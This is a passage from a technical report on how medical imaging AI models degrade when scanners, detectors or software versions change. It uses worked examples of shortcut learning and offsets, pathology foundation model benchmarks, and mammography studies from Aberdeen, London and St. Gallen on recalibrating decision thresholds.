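Suppose the hospital replaces all its machines with a new type whose images look like those from machine +1. The patients and their values of *x* stay the same, but every score now includes +2.197. The model still catches 98.2% of sick patients, but it is right about only 46.1% of healthy ones, so its accuracy falls from 93.0% to 72.1%. The share of patients it flags rises from half to 76%. If the new images looked like those from machine −1 instead, the model would miss more than half of the sick patients, as in the invented hospital where a new detector removed the grain.

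Accuracy is even lower if the association reverses, for example because two departments swap machines. *D* then matches *Y* in only 10% of cases, and the model is right in 51.3%, barely better than chance.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, created a reversal like this with real tumour slides. In the training data, each institution supplied only one class of tumour. The researchers swapped the classes in the test data, so an institution that had supplied only class 0 for training supplied only class 1 for testing. The classifiers used embeddings from three pathology foundation models, pretrained on microscope images of tissue. The baseline was an ordinary split, in which every institution supplied both classes.

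| Task and foundation model | Accuracy, ordinary split | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Two soft-tissue cancers, UNI | 94.0% | 22.4% |
| Two soft-tissue cancers, Prov-GigaPath | 94.7% | 30.7% |
| Two soft-tissue cancers, Virchow | 91.9% | 39.2% |
| Two lung cancers, UNI | 94.3% | 79.6% |

Accuracy can fall below 50% because the institution matched the class in every training case, rather than in 90% of them. In the worked example, a model trained with a 99% match would be right only about 11% of the time after the association reversed. The much smaller loss on lung cancers suggests that a model need not rely completely on an association, even a perfect one. Lin and colleagues designed the reversal as an extreme test, and their institutions differed in staining and tissue processing as well as scanners.

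### A different fault with the same symptoms

The plain model ignores the device, but it can also fail. Suppose it flags patients when *x* is above 0, and a new detector makes all lungs look slightly cloudier, adding 0.5 to every *x*. The model now catches 93.3% of sick patients instead of 84.1%, but it is right about only 69.1% of healthy ones. Its AUC stays at 0.921 because the ranking does not change. A breast-screening programme in Aberdeen had a similar problem after its mammography equipment changed.

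After the replacement, the shortcut model's score is 2x + 2.197 for every patient, and the plain model's score is 2(x + 0.5) = 2x + 1. Both scores are the true signal plus a constant, so both models behave as if someone had moved the decision threshold. If the new detector had added 1.099 to *x* instead of 0.5, the two models would score every patient identically. No one could then tell from the scores which fault had occurred, even if they knew every patient's true diagnosis.

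Results from before the replacement can separate them. The shortcut model's AUC was 0.979 for all patients together but only 0.921 among patients on the same machine. The plain model's AUC was 0.921 in both cases. The difference comes from pairs of patients on different machines:

| Pair of patients | Share of pairs | Sick patient scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sick on machine +1, healthy on machine −1 | 81% | 99.9% |
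| Both on the same machine | 18% | 92.1% |
| Sick on machine −1, healthy on machine +1 | 1% | 44.5% |

The overall AUC is the weighted average of the last column. Zech and colleagues found a similar gap between combined and single-hospital results in their pneumonia study. In real data, such a gap suggests that the model relies on the machine but doesn't prove it, because the sick patients on one machine may also have more advanced disease that is easier to see.

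The two faults also differ in how far a new threshold can correct them. Adjusting the threshold for the new detector brings both models to 84.1%, which is a full recovery for the plain model but leaves the shortcut model nine percentage points below its old result. Those points came from information about which patients went to which machine, which is no longer available.

A third fault occurs when the new instrument measures the true signal less well. If the noise in *x* doubles, the plain model correctly classifies only 69.1% of sick patients and the same percentage of healthy patients, and its AUC falls to 0.760. No threshold can repair this because the scores of sick and healthy patients now overlap more. In this report, the three faults are called a *broken shortcut*, an *offset* and *signal loss*.

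| Situation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, old machines | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 0.979 |
| Plain model, old machines | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.921 |
| Broken shortcut: every image looks like machine +1 | 98.2% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 0.921 |
| Offset: new detector adds 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.2% | 0.921 |
| Signal loss: noise doubles | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0.760 |

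A single replacement can cause all three at once. For example, a new detector may remove an old trace, brighten the image and blur fine detail.

### Why training favours the device trace

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A common choice is the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In the worked example, the loss is 0.693 for a model that always answers "50%", 0.356 for the best model that uses only the true sign, 0.325 for the best model that uses only the device, and 0.183 for the best model that uses both. The device alone therefore predicts better than the true sign alone, and it still lowers the loss after the model has learned the true sign.

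More data from the same hospital would not solve the problem. The best weight on *D* would still be 2.197, and training would only estimate it more precisely.

A device trace may also be easier to learn than the disease. Cloudy areas in the lungs vary in shape and position from patient to patient, while a machine can leave the same pattern in every image. Neural networks tend to favour simple patterns over complex ones, a tendency researchers call *simplicity bias*.

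*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle into one image. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 always appeared with a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. The networks used only the digit, which was simpler than the vehicle but no more accurate as a predictor. Replacing the vehicle did not change their predictions, and larger networks and several kinds of special training did not help.

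This preference is not inevitable. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which a standard network relied entirely on the digits. Changing the activation function, the simple calculation each unit applies to its input, could steer the network towards either half.

The strength of the trace also matters. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) used coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 90% of cases, as the machine does in the worked example. Colour accounted for about 25% of all the variation in the images, and the paper argues that networks first learn the features that vary most. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simplified network. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

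βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and true features, and α is the share of cases in which the spurious feature fits the label. With α at 0.9, the spurious feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the true one. Many device traces are much fainter than a bright colour, so we cannot assume that a network will always learn them first.

The training method can also affect how much a model relies on a spurious feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) gives a scanner's imprint on a medical image as an example of such a feature. Its experiment added an artificial pixel to images of digits. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, did better than a newer method, Muon, because it concentrated on the digit. When the pixel was bright, stochastic gradient descent concentrated on the pixel instead and did worse than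 Muon.

Once a network has learned the shortcut, it may also learn less about the disease. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a small network that the spurious feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) that a larger training set can make a network adopt more complex features, but only if they improve its predictions enough to justify the added complexity. They can improve predictions only slightly when the shortcut is already right almost every time.

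This suggests that a real model could do worse after a replacement than the worked example predicts. That example's shortcut model gives the true sign its full weight of 2, so a new threshold can bring it back to 84.1%. A network that never learned the sign properly would not recover that much. But the evidence for suppression comes from artificial images and simplified theory, not from tests with real scanners.

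### Why equally good models diverge

Two models can perform equally well on every available test and still react differently to a new instrument. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which of these models the engineers get.

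Suppose each machine in the worked example leaves two traces, a grain pattern and a text marker, and the two always agree. One model gives its full device weight of 2.197 to the grain, another gives it to the marker, and a third splits it equally. All three produce the same score for every patient, so each is 93.0% accurate. Then a software update gives every image the marker of machine +1 but leaves the grain unchanged. The model that uses the grain stays at 93.0%, the one that splits the weight falls to 88.6%, and the one that uses the marker falls to 72.1%.

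Real machines can also leave several traces at once, as the Fujifilm machines at Mount Sinai did.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from *structural* failures, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. The original worked example is structural, since any model that performs best on the training hospital's data must use the device. In the version with two traces, the reward for using the device is structural, but the choice between the grain and the marker is underspecified. Retraining with a new random start may therefore change which trace a model uses, but it doesn't remove the reward for using one.

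In one demonstration, they built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Many genetic variants are almost interchangeable as predictors because people tend to inherit them together, so each model used a different selection from the same groups of variants. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so a model's result in the first group was a poor predictor of its result in the second.

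The researchers recommended *stress tests*, which check specific behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not cover. One of their examples is testing a model on data from a different instrument. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) agrees that held-out data from the same source are not a reliable guide for choosing a model that must work elsewhere. It adds that a good result on outside data does not guarantee that the model will work elsewhere either, because an underspecified model can do well on those data by accident. In the example, the grain model would look safe in a test after the software update, then fail when the hospital replaced the detector.

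### Measuring hospital traces in pathology models

The largest body of evidence on how strongly such traces compete with disease comes from pathology. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark that tests whether the embeddings of pathology models reflect the tissue or the hospital that prepared it. The journal version, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, covers 20 foundation models. The data consist of about 100,000 small patches of tissue from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work. Simple classifiers could identify a patch's hospital from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy.

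As the worked example shows, a readable trace does not tell us how much a model will rely on it. PathoROB therefore includes a *robustness index*, which looks at the images that a model represents most similarly. For each image, it counts two kinds of neighbour:

- *SO* neighbours have the same biological class but come from another hospital.
- *OS* neighbours have another biological class but come from the same hospital.

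The index adds up these counts over all the images:

robustness index = total SO / (total SO + total OS)

If a tumour image from hospital A has six neighbours that are tumours from hospital B and two that are healthy tissue from hospital A, it contributes six SO and two OS neighbours. If every image were like this, the index would be 6/8, or 0.75. An index of 1 means that every counted neighbour shares the image's biology but not its hospital, and 0 means the reverse. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, scores in the PathoROB preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher.

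An earlier version of the index divided the number of neighbours from the same class by the number from the same hospital. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) used it to test ten models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, and only Virchow2 scored above 1. They also examined a classifier that labels an image by its nearest neighbours. When it chose the wrong cancer, the neighbours responsible often came from the same hospital as the image. This would happen 20% of the time if the hospital had no influence, but it happened more than 95% of the time for the closest neighbours in the Phikon-v2 model.

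PathoROB also includes an experiment that closely matches the worked example. Researchers train a simple classifier on fixed embeddings and gradually strengthen the association between hospital and class in the training data, measured by *Cramér's V*, which is 0 when hospital and class are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The number of training images, the share from each hospital and the share in each class all stay the same. The test set also stays the same, with every hospital supplying every class equally. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from the association.

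In the worked example, the association has a Cramér's V of 0.8. On a balanced test set, the shortcut model would be 72.1% accurate, compared with 84.1% for a model trained without the association. Guessing gives 50%, so training with the association would reduce accuracy above chance by about 35%.

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) repeated the PathoROB experiment with 20 models that represent small patches. Models with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy as the association grew, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.92 across three datasets. The index therefore predicts which models are most vulnerable to a shortcut before anyone trains a classifier for a particular task.

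They then ran a similar experiment with four models that represent whole slides of prostate tissue from two hospitals. On average from V = 0 to V = 1, the classifiers lost 6.5% of their accuracy above chance with MOOZY, 7.8% with PRISM, 18.9% with TITAN and 24.5% with Prov-GigaPath. The hospital could be identified almost perfectly from all four models' embeddings, so the differences in lost accuracy depended on how the embeddings represented the tissue as well as the hospital.

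Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (*Do Center Biases Propagate?*, 2026) found the same pattern with six foundation models and slides of skin, breast and lung cancer. They increased Cramér's V in steps of 0.25 and tested every classifier on data without the association. Accuracy generally fell as the association grew, although CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on both images and text, lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer datasets. They also tried ComBat, a statistical correction that removes differences between hospitals in the average and spread of their embeddings. It worsened the combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 comparisons.

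Other ways of improving the embeddings look more promising, though they may not remove the traces completely. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains for every model tested, with scores approaching 0.9.

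Grisi and colleagues also show why a high index can be misleading. On a dataset of breast cancer in lymph nodes, the index ignored more than half of the images because they had no SO or OS neighbours close enough to count. The researchers developed a measure that covers every image. Virchow2 had the best typical score on this measure, but 12.9% of the images were still at least as close to the wrong class from the same hospital as to the right class from another. The figure was 99.3% for Hibou-L, the worst model.

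Because the researchers varied only the association, these experiments give strong evidence that a stronger association causes a larger loss. They provide less evidence about how often real training data contain associations this strong, or how much harm a new scanner would do by itself. A hospital's trace combines the effects of its scanner, stains and tissue preparation, and PathoROB doesn't separate them. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* varied staining and scanning in controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours. It found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, especially when the training data included a few slides with different stains. This is compatible with the PathoROB results, because a model's output can contain an easily read trace that does no harm.

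## When a new instrument pushes scores past a fixed threshold

When a new detector or a software update shifts a model's scores, a fixed decision threshold flags different patients. In the clearest documented case, from Aberdeen, a software update to mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women an AI system would have called back.

### Why a small shift matters so much in screening

Suppose a model's scores for healthy women follow a normal distribution, and women with cancer score 2.33 standard deviations higher on average. The AUC is then 0.95. The clinic sets the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the healthy average, so the model flags 10% of healthy women and catches 85% of cancers. A software update then adds 0.76 standard deviations to every score. For 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer, the expected results are:

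| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women above the threshold (of 992) | 99 | 298 |
| Women with cancer above the threshold (of 8) | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Recall rate | 10.6% | 30.5% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The recall rate almost triples because the threshold is in the upper tail of the healthy women's scores, where a modest shift moves many of them above it. Most women with cancer were already above it, so the clinic detects about one more cancer but raises 199 more false alarms. The AUC does not change, as in the earlier example of an offset.

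### The software update in Aberdeen

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested Mia, a commercial system made by Kheiron Medical Technologies that gives each woman's four images a score from 0 to 1. They ran it on 55,916 past screens from NHS Grampian, the public health service for the Aberdeen area, so its scores did not affect anyone's care. The screens dated from April 2016 to March 2019, and the programme had found 450 cancers in them. All the images came from five machines of the same make and model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the researchers knew of no differences between the machines at the start.

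At the threshold of 0.1117 that Kheiron had set in advance, Mia caught 438 of the 450 cancers but would have recalled 47.7% of all the women, whereas the programme had recalled 5.0%. The AUC was 0.95, so Mia ranked the women well, but the threshold was wrong for these images. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, and calibrated it on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

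The researchers then gave Kheiron 16,204 screens from Aberdeen, which it used to set a local threshold of 0.2938. They plotted each machine's monthly recall rate at this threshold and found that it jumped abruptly on four of the five machines, at different times.

Software updates explained the jumps. A medical image file has a header, a block of text fields that record details such as the machine and its software version. The headers showed that each jump coincided with an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. According to the estimated dates in the study's supplement, Unit 4 changed in September 2016, Unit 1 in February 2019, Unit 2 in March 2019 and Unit 3 in May 2019. (The monthly figures include images taken after the main study period.) Unit 5, a mobile machine, kept the old software.

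| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate, lowest to highest | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The separate dates make this strong evidence that the update caused the rise. A change in the local population or in screening policy would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. Mia's version also stayed the same throughout. The human reader's results also make a sudden change in the women less likely. The reader's monthly recall rate varied more after the update, but the extreme months in that period included only 164 and 282 women, so more variation would be expected by chance. De Vries and colleagues note that the update included several enhancements that may have altered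 the images, but they do not identify which one affected Mia.

### Setting a threshold for each software version

The single local threshold of 0.2938 was a compromise between images from before and after the software update. Kheiron replaced it with two thresholds, one calculated from 9,672 screens with 118 cancers from before the update and the other from 6,341 screens with 97 cancers from after it. The new software's images included too few cancers at first, so the researchers supplied 35 more from Unit 4. For the old software, a woman counted as healthy only if she had a clear screen three years later. Many women screened after the update had not yet had that later screen, so the researchers had to relax the definition for the newer images.

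The rule was to choose the threshold *p* that minimises

|TPR(p) − 1 + FPR(p)|

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the sensitivity, and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 minus the specificity. The expression is therefore the gap between sensitivity and specificity, and the rule picks the threshold at which they are closest to equal. It gave 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. A woman with a score of 0.35 would thus be above the threshold on a machine with the old software and below it on a machine with the new software.

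The researchers tested the new thresholds on the 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them. These contained 303 cancers that the programme had detected.

| | Cancers caught | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 298 of 303 | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold for each software version | 277 of 303 | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 261 of 303 | 95.2% | 5.4% |

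The new thresholds avoided 16,033 recalls and missed 21 more cancers. Mia's recall rate was still more than twice the human reader's, partly because the thresholds were chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity at around 90%. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so the recall rate is almost the same as the share of healthy women flagged, and this rule will recall at least 10% of women on any machine. Recalling fewer women would require a higher threshold and mean missing more cancers, which is a clinical decision unrelated to the software update.

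The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes a later evaluation of Mia in the routine screening of 10,889 women in NHS Grampian, the health board that covers Aberdeen.

### What the Aberdeen study leaves open

The study does not show why Mia's scores rose. The new software may have made ordinary tissue look more suspicious, which would be an offset. Or it may have added or removed a device trace that Mia had learned to associate with cancer, which would be a broken shortcut. As the worked example showed, both faults can add the same constant to every score. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether image processing was correlated with cancer in Mia's training data, which the study does not report.

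It also doesn't show whether the new images made Mia worse at ranking women. An AUC for each software version would help answer this, but the supplement gives only one, 94.76%, for all the images. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 screens and 66 of the 450 cancers came from the new software, version 1.8, so both women were screened with it in fewer than 3% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC. Mia could have ranked those women much worse without noticeably changing the overall AUC.

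Unit 4 offers a rough check on whether the update weakened the signal as well as shifting the scores, because it ran the new software for about 31 of the study's 36 months, while Units 1 to 3 ran the old software for nearly the whole period. With the new thresholds, Mia caught 26 of the 31 cancers in Unit 4's test images (84%) and 246 of the 267 in images from the other three machines (92%). Specificity was about the same on all four. The update may have caused some signal loss, but the 95% confidence interval for Unit 4's sensitivity runs from 66% to 95%, so chance could easily explain the difference.

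### Google's system in London

A similar problem appeared in a live deployment several years later. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated a Google system for the NHS, first on old mammograms and then on new ones as they arrived. The old mammograms came from 115,973 women at five screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The live test covered 9,266 women at 12 sites of two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. The system scored their images without influencing their care.

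The researchers had chosen a threshold for each service from its historical data. They could not yet know which women in the live test had cancer, so after about two weeks they used the recall rate as a substitute measure of performance. It was far above their target, which was a rate no more than two percentage points higher than the first human reader's. They raised the thresholds and continued the test.

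| | Google's system | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought Service 1 to the target, but Service 2 was still more than five points above its human reader. As in Aberdeen, the ranking seemed unaffected. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the older data and the live test, though the live figure is less certain because it is based on only 73 women with cancer.

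Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to changes over the eight years between the two sets of images. The services had introduced newer machines, the human readers had become more specific, especially at Service 2, and the mix of cases had changed. The live test cannot separate these causes, but the older data allow a comparison between machines. In those data, the system recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on the Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Differences between the two groups of women may explain some of the gap.

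Aberdeen also used the Selenia Dimensions, and Kheiron had also calibrated Mia on the Lorad Selenia. Two systems from different companies therefore seem to have given unexpectedly high scores on the same newer machine. An offset in the images would explain this fairly simply. A broken shortcut seems less likely, because both companies' training data would have to contain much the same accidental correlation, though that is possible if they drew on similar screening programmes.

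### Three machines in one Swiss programme

A new machine can also lower the scores, and then a fixed threshold misses cancers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports on 22,673 mammograms from a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, where six sites used machines from three manufacturers. iCAD's ProFound AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 100. Of the 130 cancers, 115 were found at screening, and the other 15 were diagnosed within the year after a screen that readers had passed as clear.

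The researchers looked for the threshold with the highest *Youden index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They calculated this threshold once for all the machines together, which gave 23, and then for each machine separately.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Share flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
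| Sensitivity at a threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own best threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Share flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Each site used one machine at a time, so the machines scanned different groups of women. But after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors, the average score on the Philips machine was still about 10 points lower than on the others. That makes the machine a more likely cause than differences between the women.

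With the shared threshold, the system missed about a third of the cancers on the Philips machine, even though its sensitivity across the whole programme looked acceptable at 83.8%. Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers caught from 109 to 111.

On the Philips machine, though, the system still caught only 27 of 35 cancers, while two human readers and a consensus meeting had caught 33. Blum and colleagues suspect that ProFound AI was trained on too few images from this type of machine, since an iCAD executive told them that most came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. They also mention differences in image processing, quality and acquisition as possible causes. A fault of this kind would be signal loss, which cannot be fixed by changing the threshold.

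The evidence for signal loss is weaker than the gap in sensitivity suggests, because the Youden rule also gave the Philips machine the highest specificity of the three. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on the Philips machine, compared with 87.7% on the Siemens and 86.8% on the GE. With 35 cancers, the confidence interval for the Philips figure runs from 75.6% to 91.1%. A lower threshold would have caught more cancers on that machine but also raised more false alarms, so part of its poor sensitivity comes from how the researchers chose the threshold.

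### The same slides on five scanners

In all these mammography studies, different women went to different machines or came at different times. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, avoided this problem by scanning the same tissue on five scanners. They used 384 breast tumour slides, each from a different patient at a Stockholm hospital. Two of the scanners were Grundium models, one was a Philips, and two were separate Hamamatsu devices of the same model. Since the patients, tissue and stain were identical each time, any difference between the images came from the scanning.

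The researchers tested 14 encoders, 13 made for pathology and one trained on everyday photographs. To measure how much the scanner changed the embeddings, they took a slide's embedding from one scanner and looked for the most similar embedding among all 384 slides from another scanner, which ideally would belong to the same slide. Between one of the Grundium scanners and the Philips scanner, CONCHv1.5 found the right slide 81.8% of the time, but Phikon-v2 found it only 25.8% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time, so even Phikon-v2 retained much information about the tissue. But for about three in four slides, its embedding was closer to that of another patient's tumour than to that of the same tumour on the other scanner. Between the two Hamamatsu devices, nearly every match was correct with every encoder, which confirms that the mismatches came from differences between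 scanner models and not from random variation between scans.

The researchers then trained classifiers on the embeddings to predict the tumour's grade and three routine biomarkers. They used slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas for training and the 384 Stockholm slides for testing. The AUC was largely stable across scanners, although most encoders did somewhat worse at predicting grade on images from the lower-magnification Grundium scanner.

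The predicted probabilities were less stable. The researchers plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another. For most pairs of scanners, the points departed systematically from the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. Suppose 100 tumours receive an average probability of 30% for the highest grade on one scanner and 45% on another. The true share of highest-grade tumours is the same on both scanners, so the probabilities from at least one of them must be badly calibrated.

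These shifts also changed the final classifications. Agreement between the five scanners, measured with *Fleiss' kappa*, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the encoder and the task. A kappa of 1 means that a slide always gets the same classification, and 0 means that the agreement is no better than chance. A laboratory with a fixed threshold could therefore give the same tumour a different result after replacing its scanner, even though a test based on AUC had shown almost no loss.

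Larger and newer encoders were not reliably more stable. Virchow2 had one of the largest training sets and did best in the tests of hospital traces by de Jong and colleagues, but it was among the encoders whose nearest neighbours changed most between scanners. These results are compatible because an encoder can place tumours near other tumours regardless of hospital and still rearrange individual cases when the scanner changes. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most stable overall, but their classifiers were not among the most accurate.

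Thiringer and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that a scanner alone can shift a model's outputs. But their experiment does not show whether the shift is an offset or a broken shortcut, because the classifiers may have learned to use the hospital traces that Howard and colleagues found in The Cancer Genome Atlas. The study also covers only one kind of tissue from one hospital, and privacy restrictions prevent the researchers from publishing the slides, so other groups cannot check the results on the same data.

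### What a separate threshold can repair

A *device-specific threshold* is a decision threshold used only for images from one type of machine or one version of its software. Setting one takes little effort and doesn't change the model. In the earlier worked example, a new threshold fully corrected an offset but could not restore the accuracy lost when a shortcut stopped working.

The main cost is in confirmed cancers. The uncertainty in a measured sensitivity *p* from *n* cancers is roughly

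± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a sensitivity of 90%, the 97 cancers that Kheiron had for the new software in Aberdeen give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the 21 cancers on the GE machine in St. Gallen give about 13. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a margin of 5 points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. But their own older data had 876 such cancers among 115,973 women, and at that rate it would take about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations.

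Aberdeen's programme found about 150 cancers a year, or 30 for each machine. Collecting 150 from a single machine would take roughly five years, by which time the software might have changed again. Pooling all the machines with the same software would cut this to about a year, if they all received the update together. De Vries and colleagues suggest that letting users adjust the threshold would allow clinics to recalibrate, but they expect many clinics to lack the data or the expertise. They recommend representative national datasets to help set thresholds, and independent checks of whether a threshold works on the same machine and software elsewhere.

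When there are few cancers in the data, the best threshold can also depend on the scores of a handful of women. The researchers in St. Gallen had too few cancers to set the thresholds on one part of the data and test them on another, so they tested each threshold on the same women they had used to set it. Their results are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

A clinic can avoid the wait by resetting the threshold without labels, so nobody needs to know who has cancer. If 10% of women scored above the threshold before an update, the clinic can find the new threshold that 10% of women exceed afterwards. About 500 screens would measure that share to within 3 percentage points. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) proposes an automatic recalibration method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment,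 for changes in scanners and image-processing software. The research team included people from Kheiron.

Matching the distributions of scores is safe only if the mix of patients has stayed the same. Suppose a clinic installs a new detector and begins to accept women at higher genetic risk in the same month. More patients should then score above the threshold, but a method that holds the recall rate at 10% would raise the threshold as if the detector had caused the increase, and would miss cancers. The staggered updates in Aberdeen made this error unlikely there. In London, the machines, the readers and the mix of cases had all changed since the services recorded the historical data.

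### What it leaves wrong

A well-chosen threshold corrects only the decision to flag a patient. The same score still means different things on different machines, which matters if doctors see the scores. In St. Gallen, a score of 20 was above the best threshold for the Philips machine but well below the best one for the Siemens machine. Blum and colleagues warn that a radiologist who reads images from both could dismiss a suspicious area because its score looks low. They suggest that a programme might do better to use the same type of machine at every site, so that a single threshold would work.

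Moving the threshold also doesn't correct the probabilities a model reports. If a model reports a 20% risk of cancer when the true risk is 10%, a new threshold can restore the right number of recalls, but a doctor or patient who sees the 20% will still be misled. Correcting the probabilities requires recalibrating the whole range of scores, which takes enough labelled cases across that range.

A single threshold also cannot correct a shift that affects some patients more than others. For example, if a software update raises scores only for women with dense breasts, a higher threshold for everyone would reduce false alarms in that group but miss more cancers in other women. The overall recall rate could return to normal while both groups got worse decisions than before. In Aberdeen, recall rates still varied among machines of the same model after each software version had its own threshold,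 from 11.9% on Unit 3 to 15.5% on Unit 5. The differences were too large to be due to chance alone, but the study does not establish whether they came from the machines or from the women screened on them.

This work has to continue for as long as the system is in use. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, points out that a programme buys one version of an AI system, calibrated for particular hardware, and that both are likely to change during the contract. The review also found that several studies did not report which version of the AI they had tested, which makes their thresholds hard to reuse. Any update to the machine or the model can make a threshold out of date, and patients may receive wrong results until someone notices.

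Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to compensate for moderate changes, but think a large change in how machines acquire images may require retraining the model. Blum and colleagues recommend that programmes stop using the algorithm on any machine where its scores no longer separate sick patients from healthy ones well enough.

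## When a new instrument or record system degrades the inputs themselves

A new threshold helps only if a model's scores still separate sick patients from healthy ones, and after some changes they no longer do. Sometimes the new data contain less information about the disease, as when the noise doubled in the earlier example of signal loss, so no model could do as well as before. In other cases the information is still there, but in a form the old model cannot use. Engineers can then fix the problem by retraining the model or converting the new inputs into a form it can use.

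### Scanner manufacturers compared

In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse neural networks perform on images from another manufacturer's scanner. They used seven public datasets of CT, MRI and X-ray images and divided each into two groups by manufacturer, such as Siemens and all others. They trained one network on each group and tested both networks on held-out patients from both groups, repeating the experiment ten times with different random seeds. They measured performance by AUC, which does not depend on the decision threshold, so changing the threshold could not recover the losses they found.

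Networks did worse on the other manufacturer's images in 11 of the 14 comparisons. AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT.

Each of these comparisons uses one network's results on two groups of patients, and one group may be harder to diagnose. The table below rearranges the results for six of the datasets so that each row compares two networks on images from the same group of scanners.

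| Test images | Network trained on the same group | Network trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.657 |
| Prostate MRI, other makes | 0.692 | 0.505 |
| Breast MRI, GE | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Breast MRI, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.764 |
| Chest X-ray, manufacturer "3" | 0.898 | 0.801 |
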